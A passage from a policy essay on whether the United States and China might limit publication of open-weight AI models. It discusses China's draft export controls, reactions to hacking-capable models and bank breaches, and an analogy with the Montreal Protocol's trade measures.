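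Registration in China can also become a stricter requirement. Since 2023, companies there have registered chatbots and other algorithms with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two scholars' views of that system. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies had to register but did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The written rule was the same in both accounts, which differed in how long officials were willing to make a company wait.

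State media present the draft as routine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) notes that the ministries have revised the list several times since 2001, and quotes an economist who hopes the update will stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. Yuyuan Tantian says the ministries started drafting it in the first half of the year and changed parts of it after companies raised concerns. A sudden ban on publishing models is less likely because the companies that publish them helped shape the rules.

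By early December, the ministries had apparently not announced a final list, so the temporary registration requirement remained. But the draft brings large models into export law for the first time. The ministries could require an ordinary licence for publishing models without a new law, by removing publishing from the list of cases that get an automatic licence. Exporters would then face a system much like the one Chen Bing proposed in May. Because China produces so many of the strongest open models, this change would affect the renewal of open models more than any American release rule could.

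### Whether shocks moved governments the same way

Governments sometimes change course after an alarming event. Three developments in 2026 might have had this effect: the appearance of Anthropic's Mythos models, the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the breaches at South Korean banks.

Mythos alarmed both Washington and Beijing, but it gave Washington a reason to restrict the model and Beijing a reason to build its own. American officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would misuse it, so they cut off foreigners' access. Chinese officials feared that the United States would use it against China, according to two of Reuters' sources. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed a Mythos of its own. If a Chinese company builds one, the October draft suggests that officials will want some control over where it goes.

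GLM-5.3 was a domestic problem for China. Z.ai had released it in stages, as Wagner and Lindblad noted in their newsletter on AI safety in China, and anyone could download it by the time the ministries proposed controls on AI hacking tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the two events together. The ministry mentioned the danger of malicious code reaching criminals and other non-state groups. But the proposal excludes technology already in the public domain, so it would not cover GLM-5.3, and the next version could qualify for an automatic licence unless officials put it in the prohibited category.

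The South Korean attacks in September and October, in which someone reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into banks, came closest to the kind of visible harm governments might learn from. They happened too late to have prompted the Chinese draft, which was in preparation by June. In Washington, the House chairmen cited the attacks as a warning but proposed bans that would not have stopped the attacker.

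The breaches would be a stronger argument for limits on publication if investigators could show that the attacker needed an open model. If a closed model or an older tool would have worked as well, the breaches mainly show weaknesses in the banks' security. Someone who builds a tool on DeepSeek's weights may have chosen them only because they are cheap.

Each government responded with powers and policies it already favoured. The United States controlled an American company's service and considered limits on federal purchasing, while China extended a decades-old export list. Neither stopped its own developers from publishing weights. A much worse attack might lead them to do so, especially if it hurt the country whose developers had published the model. China has so far had little reason to see foreign victims of Chinese models as its own problem, but that might change if attackers used the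 same models against Chinese banks.

### What made the ozone limits general

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which a few countries' limits on a product became almost universal. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Other countries kept making the sprays, and CFCs remained common in refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties later ended nearly all CFC production.

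The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly for countries to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out and earns $10 million a year from selling refrigerators to each of ten other countries. If three of those countries are members, it loses $30 million in sales and is still better off outside. If six are members, it loses $60 million and is better off joining. Once it joins, the countries still outside lose another buyer and have a stronger reason to join too.

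Political scientists call this coercion, but financial help made it easier to accept. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after richer members had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

Substitutes mattered as much, because chemical companies could replace CFCs in most uses and people could still buy refrigerators. The producers also came to benefit from a worldwide limit. DuPont, the largest, faced American rules that might have put it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and it expected to sell the replacements. Its lobbying for a worldwide limit is the kind that Bradford's theory predicts.

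Open weights have no equivalent trade measure at present. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator, but a hotel booking service built on a retrained Qwen model looks like any other. Governments could instead refuse to buy from companies that use open-weight models, or bar foreign developers that publish them from selling services in their markets. Like a fine, such a ban would work better against Alibaba than against DeepSeek, just as a threat to refrigerator sales works only on a country that exports them.

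American chips are the most promising inducement for China, because Chinese developers want more of them than they can get. The United States could offer to relax its export controls if China limited the publication of its strongest models. It has not made this offer publicly, and the current controls do not depend on whether a laboratory publishes its models. The controls may even encourage publication, since a company short of chips benefits from letting others run its models. China might also suspect that the United States would tighten the controls again once Chinese developers had lost their foreign users.

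Some users can replace open-weight models more easily than others. A programmer with routine tasks can often use a closed service instead of a downloaded model, though at a higher price. A closed service is a poor replacement for a government that worries about losing access, as the shutdown of Fable and Mythos showed. A company that retrains models on private data may not find a substitute at all.

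Companies that sell closed models are in a position like DuPont's, since a worldwide limit on open weights would remove their cheapest competitors. Most of the leading ones are American. Chinese developers could substitute paid access for published weights, which the October draft would allow, but Li Zixuan's remark suggests that many foreign customers would refuse it. If those customers became willing to send their data to Chinese servers, or if trusted companies abroad ran the models under private contracts, Beijing could restrict downloads at a much lower cost to Chinese companies.

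The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol also agreed that ozone loss was harmful, though they argued about its size and about who should pay. Governments have no such agreement about open-weight models, and many want more of them, including several that worry about hacking.

### Talks with Washington and an organisation in Shanghai

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important developers. The two governments have agreed that humans should control decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI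 arms race has a new front* (2026).

None of this commits either country to limit open weights. The incident channel could still matter because it gives both governments a common source of evidence. If an attacker used a Chinese model against an American hospital, officials could exchange information about how it happened before making public accusations. Governments need such evidence to learn from incidents, and at present each has reasons to doubt what the other says. American officials also accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models, so Beijing may see any proposal to limit Chinese releases as an attempt to protect American companies.

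China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries became founding members. Chatham House describes all of them as countries of the Global South, including Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Russia. China has promised 5,000 training places through regional centres and wants many more members. Cheung and Wang compare the organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in the previous decade to lend to developing countries, except that the new organisation mainly offers models instead of loans.

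Any policy on open weights that the organisation spreads will probably be permissive. Its members join partly to get better access to AI, which limits on publication would reduce. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that Xi endorsed "open-source" AI at the conference where the organisation began. Brazil has joined while its legislature considers a law based partly on Europe's, so a government can evidently follow Europe's approach to risk while also adopting China's approach to access.

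The organisation could also help China restrict exports later. The October draft promises members easier terms for technology they need for training, sharing and joint rules, but this gives members little while anyone can download the weights. If Beijing began to keep its best models private, it could still share them with members, which would give other countries a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. But a government that joined to get Chinese models would not need to limit its own developers.
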